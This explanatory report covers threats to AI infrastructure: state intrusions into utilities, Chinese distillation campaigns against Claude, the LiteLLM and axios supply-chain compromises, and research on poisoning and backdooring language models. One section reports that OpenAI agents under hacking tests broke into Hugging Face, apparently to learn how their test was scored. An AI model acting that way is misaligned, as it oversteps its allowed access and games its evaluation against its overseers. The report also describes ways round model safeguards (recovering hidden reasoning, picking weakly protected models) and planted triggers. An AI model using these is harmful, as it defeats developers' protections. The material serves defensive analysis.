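A threat of this kind can survive even if defenders find most of the intrusions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hackers have access to 40 utilities and each intrusion has an independent 25% chance of lasting until a crisis. On average ten would last, and the chance of at least one lasting is more than 99.99%. China could therefore threaten blackouts somewhere in America with some confidence, but a plan to stop one fleet from leaving one port would probably fail, because the intrusion at the utility supplying that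 port would have only a 25% chance of lasting. In practice the chances are not independent, because a single discovery can expose many intrusions at once.

On the American scale of deniability, Volt Typhoon began as a covert operation and became closer to a deniable one after its exposure. A private hint suits a deniable operation because China can let Washington know whom to fear and still deny everything in public. The group's continued efforts to hide suggest that China wants American officials to know that it has access, but not where.

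Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the access as a way to "coerce, deter, or delay" American decisions in a crisis. The remarks in Geneva were at most a signal, since nobody reported a specific demand. No public evidence shows that they changed American policy on Taiwan, though successful deterrence would be hard to see from outside.

### Salt Typhoon and the data-centre operator

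A second Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, has mostly spied. The FBI says the group has been active since at least 2019 (The Washington Times, 2025). It broke into large telecoms companies and the systems they use to carry out government surveillance orders, and it targeted the calls and texts of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

Some of what Salt Typhoon stole could also help someone plan a disruptive attack. Between January 2023 and March 2024, the group took 1,462 network configuration files from about 70 government and infrastructure organisations, including some in energy, according to ITPro's *'All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised'*. It later took administrators' passwords and network diagrams from a state's Army National Guard. A Homeland Security memo reported by Defense One (2025) warned that this theft could make further break-ins easier. Sutton treats both groups as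 part of the same pre-positioning effort. The advisory from CISA (2025) and its partners describes activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's as feeding a global espionage system, which seems to fit what the group has done so far better than pre-positioning does.

Nextgov's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center and residential* (June 2025) reported that the hackers had probably reached Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-centre operators. The evidence for this is weaker than the headline implies. One anonymous source said CISA had listed Digital Realty as "potentially compromised". The NSA's firmer judgement, that a company had likely been hit, concerned the internet provider Comcast.

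Comcast said it had found no evidence that Salt Typhoon had affected its corporate network. Digital Realty did not answer Nextgov's requests for comment. The agencies' lists of victims differed. At two large telecoms companies, outside lawyers had reportedly told security staff not to look for signs of the group, so a lack of findings there would be weak evidence that the companies were unaffected.

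Digital Realty has more than 300 data centres, and its clients include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia. It provides the building, power, cooling and connections, while customers install their own servers, so breaking into Digital Realty's network would not by itself give an intruder the customers' data. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global, told Nextgov that the added danger was that intruders could watch traffic moving between services, which companies may protect less carefully because it never crosses the open internet. Model weights copied from storage to a cloud service could travel this way, and encrypting them would stop an eavesdropper from using them. There is no public report that Salt Typhoon looked for model weights.

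### The connection to AI

There seems to be no public evidence that either group sought access because of AI. The dates suggest that AI was not Volt Typhoon's original motive. If some of its intrusions were at least five years old in early 2024, they began by early 2019, well before the present rush to build AI data centres. Later intrusions could have had other motives.

The recent targets fit a military motive better than an interest in AI. Most were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Texas has some of the country's largest AI sites. Hawaii has very little AI computing but hosts the headquarters of American forces in the Pacific. Lumen thinks the hackers were preparing to disrupt networks connected to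 that region.

In September 2024, Chinese hackers known as QTFY, working through a private company in Nanjing, broke into three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. Several of the department's laboratories have supercomputers that scientists use for AI. But QTFY also targeted NASA, hospitals and the Federal Reserve, so it may have targeted the laboratories simply because they were government institutions.

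Fitzsimmons says that expanding the grid to keep up with the AI race gives adversaries more ways in. CISA warns that Volt Typhoon could use its access to the utilities and other organisations it has entered to tamper with the air conditioning in their server rooms. AI data centres depend on cooling too.

An attack on a utility would be less certain to work. Backup generators can power a data centre through a short blackout, as they did when a London substation burned. But a site that cools its equipment by evaporation also needs a great deal of water, which generators can't supply. Even a company that has spent billions on chips may depend on a small local water department with no security staff.

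Anyone who wanted to stop a particular training run would need access to the right utility at the right time, which is much harder than causing a blackout somewhere. AI sites are more likely to lose power because of an attack on something else. If China cut power to a port during a war over Taiwan, a data centre on the same part of the grid could lose its supply too.

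## Copying served models through mass queries

Customer access is enough to copy some of a model's abilities, whereas stealing its weights requires getting into the systems that hold or carry them. A competitor can send a served model a large number of questions, keep the answers and train a second model on them, a method called distillation. American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this through tens of thousands of false accounts, and in 2026 the US government took up the accusation.

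### How one model learns from another's answers

Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The student's developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually chose. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to L, while one to which it gave 80% adds only 0.22. Over many answers, small changes to the student's weights make it respond more like the teacher.

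The teacher model's weights stay on its servers. The student model has different weights, may be much smaller, and can learn only from the teacher's answers. Its developer can also leave refusals out of the training data, so the student may not learn to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

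The most valuable answers include a chain of thought, the teacher model's step-by-step reasoning, because the student model can then learn each step as well as the conclusion. The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error.

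Ordinary customers also ask for code, explanations and grading, so it is hard to tell from a single request whether the sender is trying to copy the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

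### The companies' accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and hidden their access behind third-party routers. Google made a similar accusation against Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

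Anthropic published the most detailed figures on 23 February, saying that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got around this by using proxy services that resell it.

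Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports higher numbers and describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times February's total for three companies. It attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

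The September totals also cover more than training-data collection, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had been quietly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off its answers as their own models' work. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude to produce training data, but did not serve them Claude's answers.

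### How much each account sent

In the February case, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 667 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they ran for 100 days, the average account sent fewer than seven requests a day, which is unremarkable for someone who uses a chatbot at work. Banning one such account would have reduced the companies' exchanges by about 0.004%.

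Dates or daily figures are available for later cases. The Alibaba figures for April to June come from an accusation Anthropic made in June, which Lawfare reported. The rest come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
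| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

At its peak, Alibaba's average account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night. A person would not type requests that steadily, but automated coding tools can send many requests for one task, so even this rate alone might not expose an account.

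Averages can also hide a few very busy accounts. If a tenth of February's 24,000 accounts had sent 90% of the exchanges, those 2,400 would have sent 6,000 each and the others about 74 each. Anthropic has not published the distribution, so it is unclear how many accounts a simple usage limit would have caught.

### Finding the campaigns and resisting them

Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

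Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with support from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Outsiders cannot check most of this because the companies hold the logs. But the evidence Anthropic describes is much more specific than a resemblance between two models' answers, which could arise if both had trained on the same internet text.

In February Anthropic said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which resellers often exploited. It had also built software to recognise distillation patterns and was sharing technical evidence with other laboratories and cloud providers. By September it was trying to trace networks of accounts to the organisation behind them, so it could act against all the accounts together. Users it suspects may now have to prove their identity.

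Other changes make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted reference that Anthropic's servers can use to find the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract Claude's reasoning.

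American agencies advise providers to vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the user, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These measures could spoil a distiller's training data, but they could also harm honest customers. A business that runs automated software tests all night could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why.

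Account controls don't protect conversations that someone else has already collected. Some proxy services save their users' exchanges with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors so it could train on Claude's answers without querying the model directly.

### Companies acting for profit, or for the state?

The strongest official claim about Beijing's role is in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes their campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, because a company that copies a competitor for profit with its government's knowledge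 is not acting as the government's proxy.

Most published details suggest commercial motives. The companies saved on research and computing, and MiniMax's campaign fitted its product schedule. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its own model to collect conversations it could replay through Claude. Even DeepSeek's use of Claude to write answers that would satisfy Chinese censors has a commercial explanation, since chatbots sold in China have to comply with censorship.

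The forwarded requests are better evidence against close state direction. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data on a single person, including footage from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu. The user thought Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing the data, but Moonshot had sent it to Claude. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests from someone working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, exposing live database passwords. A Chinese intelligence service running these operations would hardly have chosen to send such material to an American company. Chinese intelligence might still have known about the distillation but not the forwarding.

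The Chinese state can benefit from distillation without ordering it. The army-linked user apparently already relied on a Chinese commercial model, and distillation that improved such models would help users like this one too. Just Security notes that American intelligence agencies believe China has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Such a strategy would give Beijing a reason to tolerate distillation, but it doesn't show that officials organised it.

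### Washington's response and Beijing's denial

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

A day later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. His central accusation was that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns using proxy accounts and tricks to get past models' restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2026). The White House promised to share intelligence with AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale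 AI model distillation*. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that any of this would frighten Chinese laboratories. The government took a harder tone in September with the joint advisory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. His wording does not specify which attacks cross that line.

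The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates, in which case the stated period is wrong. The error is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's account of which American models DeepSeek used to train which of its own, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

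China rejects the accusations. Its Washington embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and in September the foreign ministry said the country's progress reflected its own scientific strength. The commerce ministry said Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back China's AI industry. The companies have defended themselves much less in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer questions about the State Department's cable, according to GMA Network.

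Both governments had diplomatic reasons to speak forcefully. The White House issued its memorandum as President Trump prepared to visit Beijing, and the advisory appeared shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

### Common practice and the accusers' interests

Distillation is a standard technique, and American laboratories use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The commerce ministry's countercharge also has some support. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi's weights are public, so using it does not require a false identity.

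The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and distillation threatens the prices the accusers can charge. Anthropic, which has long favoured export controls on advanced chips, also cites distillation as a reason for them. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, critics accuse the same American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

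These interests are a good reason to doubt the broadest claims, such as the agencies' view that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Chinese companies also do their own research, and copying a model's answers doesn't by itself show a laboratory how to surpass it. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but this doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

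The objection is weaker as a defence of how the companies got access. Training on a competitor's outputs may be no more than a breach of contract, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether it is theft. But Anthropic also says the proxy networks opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used stolen access keys, which would be fraud regardless of how the buyers used the answers.

### Using a model to attack others

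In November 2025 Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had Claude attack other organisations with a high degree of autonomy. The evidence of state involvement is stronger than in the distillation cases, but the group was using Claude rather than copying it.

The same is true of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's September report. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected.

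Distillation could make such misuse harder to stop. Anthropic can ban a spy from Claude but cannot control a copy running on the spy's own machines. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, tried to distill cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model before releasing GLM 5.3. Its employees gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protections.

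The distillers wanted the AI model itself, so their target is clearer than in any of the earlier cases. They did not shut down its servers or attach a demand to what they took. The threats of sanctions and countermeasures came later, from the two governments. Beijing can easily deny involvement because the companies had their own reasons to act, and those reasons may be the whole explanation. The campaigns are better described as commercial copying than as hybrid attacks unless evidence emerges that officials directed them.

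## Compromised software in the systems that serve models

Companies that serve AI models run a lot of software they did not write. In March 2026, attackers altered two widely used open-source packages within a week of each other. A criminal group put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models. A group that Google links to North Korea put a remote-control program into axios, which many kinds of software use to communicate over the web. Both were supply-chain compromises, attacks that reach victims through software, hardware or services the victims trust. Both reached companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI.

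### How one package reaches many firms

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. A customer's question goes to the bank's application, then to a gateway, a program that chooses which model should answer and forwards the question. The model may run on the bank's own chips or belong to a company such as OpenAI. The answer returns by the same route.

Developers build much of the software that serves models from packages, which are ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages rely on other packages, which install automatically. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that some developers had LiteLLM without choosing it, because tools they used to build AI applications depend on it.

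The gateway also needs a credential for every outside model it uses, usually an API key, which works like a password between programs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls such keys a primary target of state-sponsored thieves because they give lasting and often broad access. A gateway connected to five AI companies holds keys to all five, so a thief who copies them can use all five services in the victim's name. Thieves can also readily sell such keys. Anthropic says the proxy networks behind the distillation campaigns used stolen keys, though no public evidence connects those keys to LiteLLM.

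Whether a firm receives an altered package depends largely on how it installs updates. A firm that always asks for the latest version may receive the altered one within minutes. Firms can instead "pin" a package, which means naming the exact version they want and, ideally, checking the file's digital fingerprint. They then keep that version until someone decides to change it.

### LiteLLM

On 24 March attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its software. The attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The altered versions searched a victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's public source code was not altered, so a customer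 who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user's report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right, because the number of downloads fits the longer window better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions, and it puts normal installations of all LiteLLM versions at about 1,700 a minute. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads average about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which is plausible if a little under half of installations fetch the latest version. Over 40 minutes, they would average nearly 3,000 a minute, far more than the normal rate for all versions together.

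Luck played a large part in the discovery. According to the security company Trend Micro, a programming mistake by the attackers crashed victims' machines, and without it the theft might have continued unnoticed.

There are far fewer victims than downloads, because one company's automated systems may install the same package many times a day. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports a police estimate of more than 1,000 victim organisations and 500,000 exposed credentials across TeamPCP's whole campaign, of which the LiteLLM compromise was one part.

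Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service were not affected, nor were companies that ran its official ready-made gateway, because that gateway uses fixed versions of its packages. Many of the gateways handling users' requests were therefore probably safe. Developers' computers and the automated systems that build software were more exposed, and they often hold the same keys as the gateways.

The best-known victim is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code. That is more than 13 times the 300 gigabytes that Australian police give as a minimum for the whole campaign.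 The gang may have exaggerated or got the data some other way. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The fear was that the exposed data revealed how the laboratories train their models. A laboratory can lose such secrets through a supplier even if nobody enters its own network. An intruder who altered the data instead of copying it could try to poison a model, but nobody has reported that in this case.

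The group behind the attack calls itself TeamPCP. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* cites two security companies, Snyk and Endor Labs, that tracked the group as it used credentials stolen from one project to enter the next. On 26 August Australian police charged two men from Perth with a combined 14 offences and alleged that both were "principal participants" who received cryptocurrency for their work. No court has tested the charges yet, but they identify suspects, which an analysis of malicious code can rarely do. No public evidence suggests that a state directed the men.

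### axios

On 31 March attackers published the first altered version of the axios package. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the lead maintainer's timeline and account of the attack. The attackers had begun targeting him about two weeks before the release, using a fake company and an elaborate impersonation of its founder, and eventually gained control of his computer and npm account.

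Detection was much faster than with LiteLLM. An automated scanner run by the security company Socket flagged the first altered version in about six minutes, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. About half an hour later, users began to post warnings, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. A colleague of the maintainer contacted npm at 01:38 UTC, and npm removed the altered versions at 03:15, almost three hours after the first appeared.

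There is no public count of downloads of the altered Axios versions comparable to PyPI's. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google's threat researchers, puts the package's normal downloads at over 100 million a week. At that rate, there would have been about 1.7 million downloads while the first altered version was available, but an unknown share of those users had pinned an older version. Google later helped affected customers in 13 countries.

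The program hidden in axios could list a victim's files and run further programs on the attackers' instructions, so what the attackers took would have varied between machines. No overall account of what they took exists.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, reports that an automated process the company uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the altered package. The process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI, so anyone who copied the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but it replaced the certificate and required Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

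Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that hacks for money. The malicious program was a newer version of one the group had used before, and the attackers connected through a commercial VPN server that the group had also used. The program is better evidence than the server, because many customers can share a VPN server, while the two versions of the program had several unusual details in common. Even so, hackers can copy or buy code, and Google's chief analyst spoke of a "suspected" North Korean actor to The Hacker News (2026). The security company CrowdStrike also blamed a North Korean group, with moderate confidence, according to VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise*. CrowdStrike's agreement adds some support, though less if both companies were mainly examining the same program.

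### What a day's delay would have prevented

Both altered packages were gone from the registries in about three hours, so a firm that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them. OpenAI had set no such delay for its signing process and had not pinned the relevant component to an exact version. Afterward, it began adding delays across the company.

OpenAI was still rolling out the new settings when a third attack came in May, through a set of JavaScript packages called TanStack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malicious code reached two employees' computers that did not yet have them. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, and OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates again. The Record lists TanStack among TeamPCP's targets.

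Waiting to install new releases also delays fixes for known security flaws. PyPI recommends waiting about three days, with an exception for urgent fixes. Waiting only helps if someone finds the malicious code in the meantime. Socket's scanner would have caught the altered axios even if nobody had installed it. But the malicious code in LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a machine, so it might have been found later if every user had waited.

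*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that in July Dependabot, a tool that proposes software updates automatically, began waiting three days by default before proposing a new release. Because many firms never change default settings, this will probably protect more companies than more advice would. PyPI also wants projects to replace permanent publishing keys with ones that expire quickly, and LiteLLM has done so.

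### State hackers who steal for money

North Korean hackers are hard to distinguish from criminals by what they are after, which is the usual test, because they have long used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency. The proceeds are widely thought to help fund the government. An attack by UNC1069 and one by TeamPCP may both begin with stolen credentials and end with stolen money. They differ mainly in who gives the orders and who receives the proceeds, and the malicious code doesn't show either.

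The number of victims is a better clue, though not a reliable one. Vanderlee and Carrera distinguish attacks on open-source packages, which spread widely and are discovered quickly, from the rarer tampering with one company's own software or update system. Most of the recent cases of such tampering were espionage, and the attackers deliberately limited the number of victims. One such compromise, of the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++, lasted from June to December 2025. Suspected state hackers carried out the axios attack, but it spread as widely as a criminal one.

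A spy who wanted a laboratory's model weights would have good reason to prefer the method that is harder to detect, so the two conspicuous attacks in March are poor evidence about whether anyone has tried a stealthier attack on serving software.

When no one knows who carried out an attack of this kind, criminals are the more likely suspects. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* links TeamPCP to 45 of 132 incidents with an identified culprit, and UNC1069 to about five. But a state can also benefit from a crime it did not order. TeamPCP sold some of what it stole, and a foreign intelligence service could buy a laboratory's cloud credentials as easily as an extortion gang could. Investigators would then find traces of the criminals at the point of entry. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

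### Chosen, or merely caught?

The axios attack almost certainly hit OpenAI by chance. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on axios, and most software that uses it has nothing to do with AI. The attackers chose the maintainer carefully but apparently didn't select the companies downstream. OpenAI says attackers are increasingly going after shared software "rather than any single company".

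The answer is less clear for LiteLLM, because altering it mostly affects people building AI applications. Vanderlee and Carrera also report that TeamPCP tried to move from compromised AI software into its victims' wider networks. But the group attacked several security tools and a telecoms package in the same weeks, and it seems to have obtained LiteLLM's credentials through Trivy. It may have compromised LiteLLM only because it had access to a package that handles many cloud credentials, which would attract thieves with no interest in AI.

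A company compromised by chance can still become a target later. The malware in axios let its operators inspect each infected machine before deciding what to do, so they could have noticed that one belonged to an AI laboratory and kept their access to it. OpenAI found no sign that they did. No public account of either attack reports stolen model weights, an altered model or an interruption to model serving.

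### The intruder at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its AI agents, which it had been testing on hacking tasks, were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI acknowledged in a report that month that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

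Neither a foreign government nor a criminal gang was behind the skilled break-in at an AI company, though it could easily have passed for a government's work in a year of so much state hacking.

| Question | LiteLLM | axios | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a state behind it? | No public evidence of one | Probably a North Korean group, on technical evidence from security companies | No, OpenAI's agents were responsible |
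| Can the state deny it? | Does not arise | Yes, easily | Does not arise |
| Was there a demand or signal? | Extortion for money by associated gangs | None known | None known |
| Was AI infrastructure the target? | Possibly, since AI developers are its main users | Probably not | Yes |

Good evidence links state hackers only to the axios attack, and they probably wanted money. The extortion that followed the LiteLLM attack was ordinary criminal coercion by a gang that wanted companies to pay. Neither attack has a known connection to a wider state campaign against AI companies, so on present evidence neither counts as a hybrid attack on AI infrastructure.

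## Poisoning a model during training

A company can remove an altered software package within hours of finding it. The effect of harmful training examples is much harder to undo, because training spreads it through the model's weights, and the developer may have to train the model again. Researchers have shown that this kind of data poisoning works on small models. It is much less clear whether an attacker could plant a dangerous behaviour in a leading commercial model, or whether any state has tried.

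### Why a state might want to corrupt a model

Poisoning is harder to detect and trace than a fire or break-in, which usually has a known date and place and leaves evidence of who did it. Poisoned text can sit on a public website for months before a developer collects it, and people may use the resulting model for months more before anyone suspects a problem. By then, the account that posted the text may no longer exist. Models also make many mistakes without being attacked, so a developer who notices a strange answer will probably look for an ordinary fault first.

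*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical Chinese operation of this kind in 2028. A coding model adds subtle security flaws only to software it recognises as American, and rarely enough to stay within a normal error rate. The developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell which of the code written in those nine months is safe.

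An attacker could also make a model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think it is fairly easy to detect because developers routinely test their models' abilities. A small drop in ability might still be mistaken for a disappointing training run. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who use or check it. The loyalty needs no trigger, and the beneficiary could be a state, a company or a single executive. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models are capable enough to scheme for an attacker across many situations. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a leading model already knows what the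 Chinese Communist Party wants, but that getting it to pursue those aims may take far more poisoned data than getting it to react to a trigger.

### The 250-document experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text collected largely from the public web.

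They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

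The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was harmless: on seeing the trigger, the model was supposed to produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability of each one. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from those before them. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

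The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models, that is

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, poisoning the largest model as heavily as the smallest would have taken about 5,400 documents. Banerjee and Aarne use the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, for which the same percentage would mean about two million. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker still needs only 250, and larger training sets give that attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text.

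A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker would normally need an insider or a compromised supplier to poison it.

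### What it leaves open

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety measures. A 13-billion-parameter model is also small compared with today's leading models.

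The main experiment stopped before the safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate test, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. That is encouraging, but the researchers could teach the model the opposite behaviour because they knew what they had planted. A real developer would have to remove the backdoor without knowing what it did.

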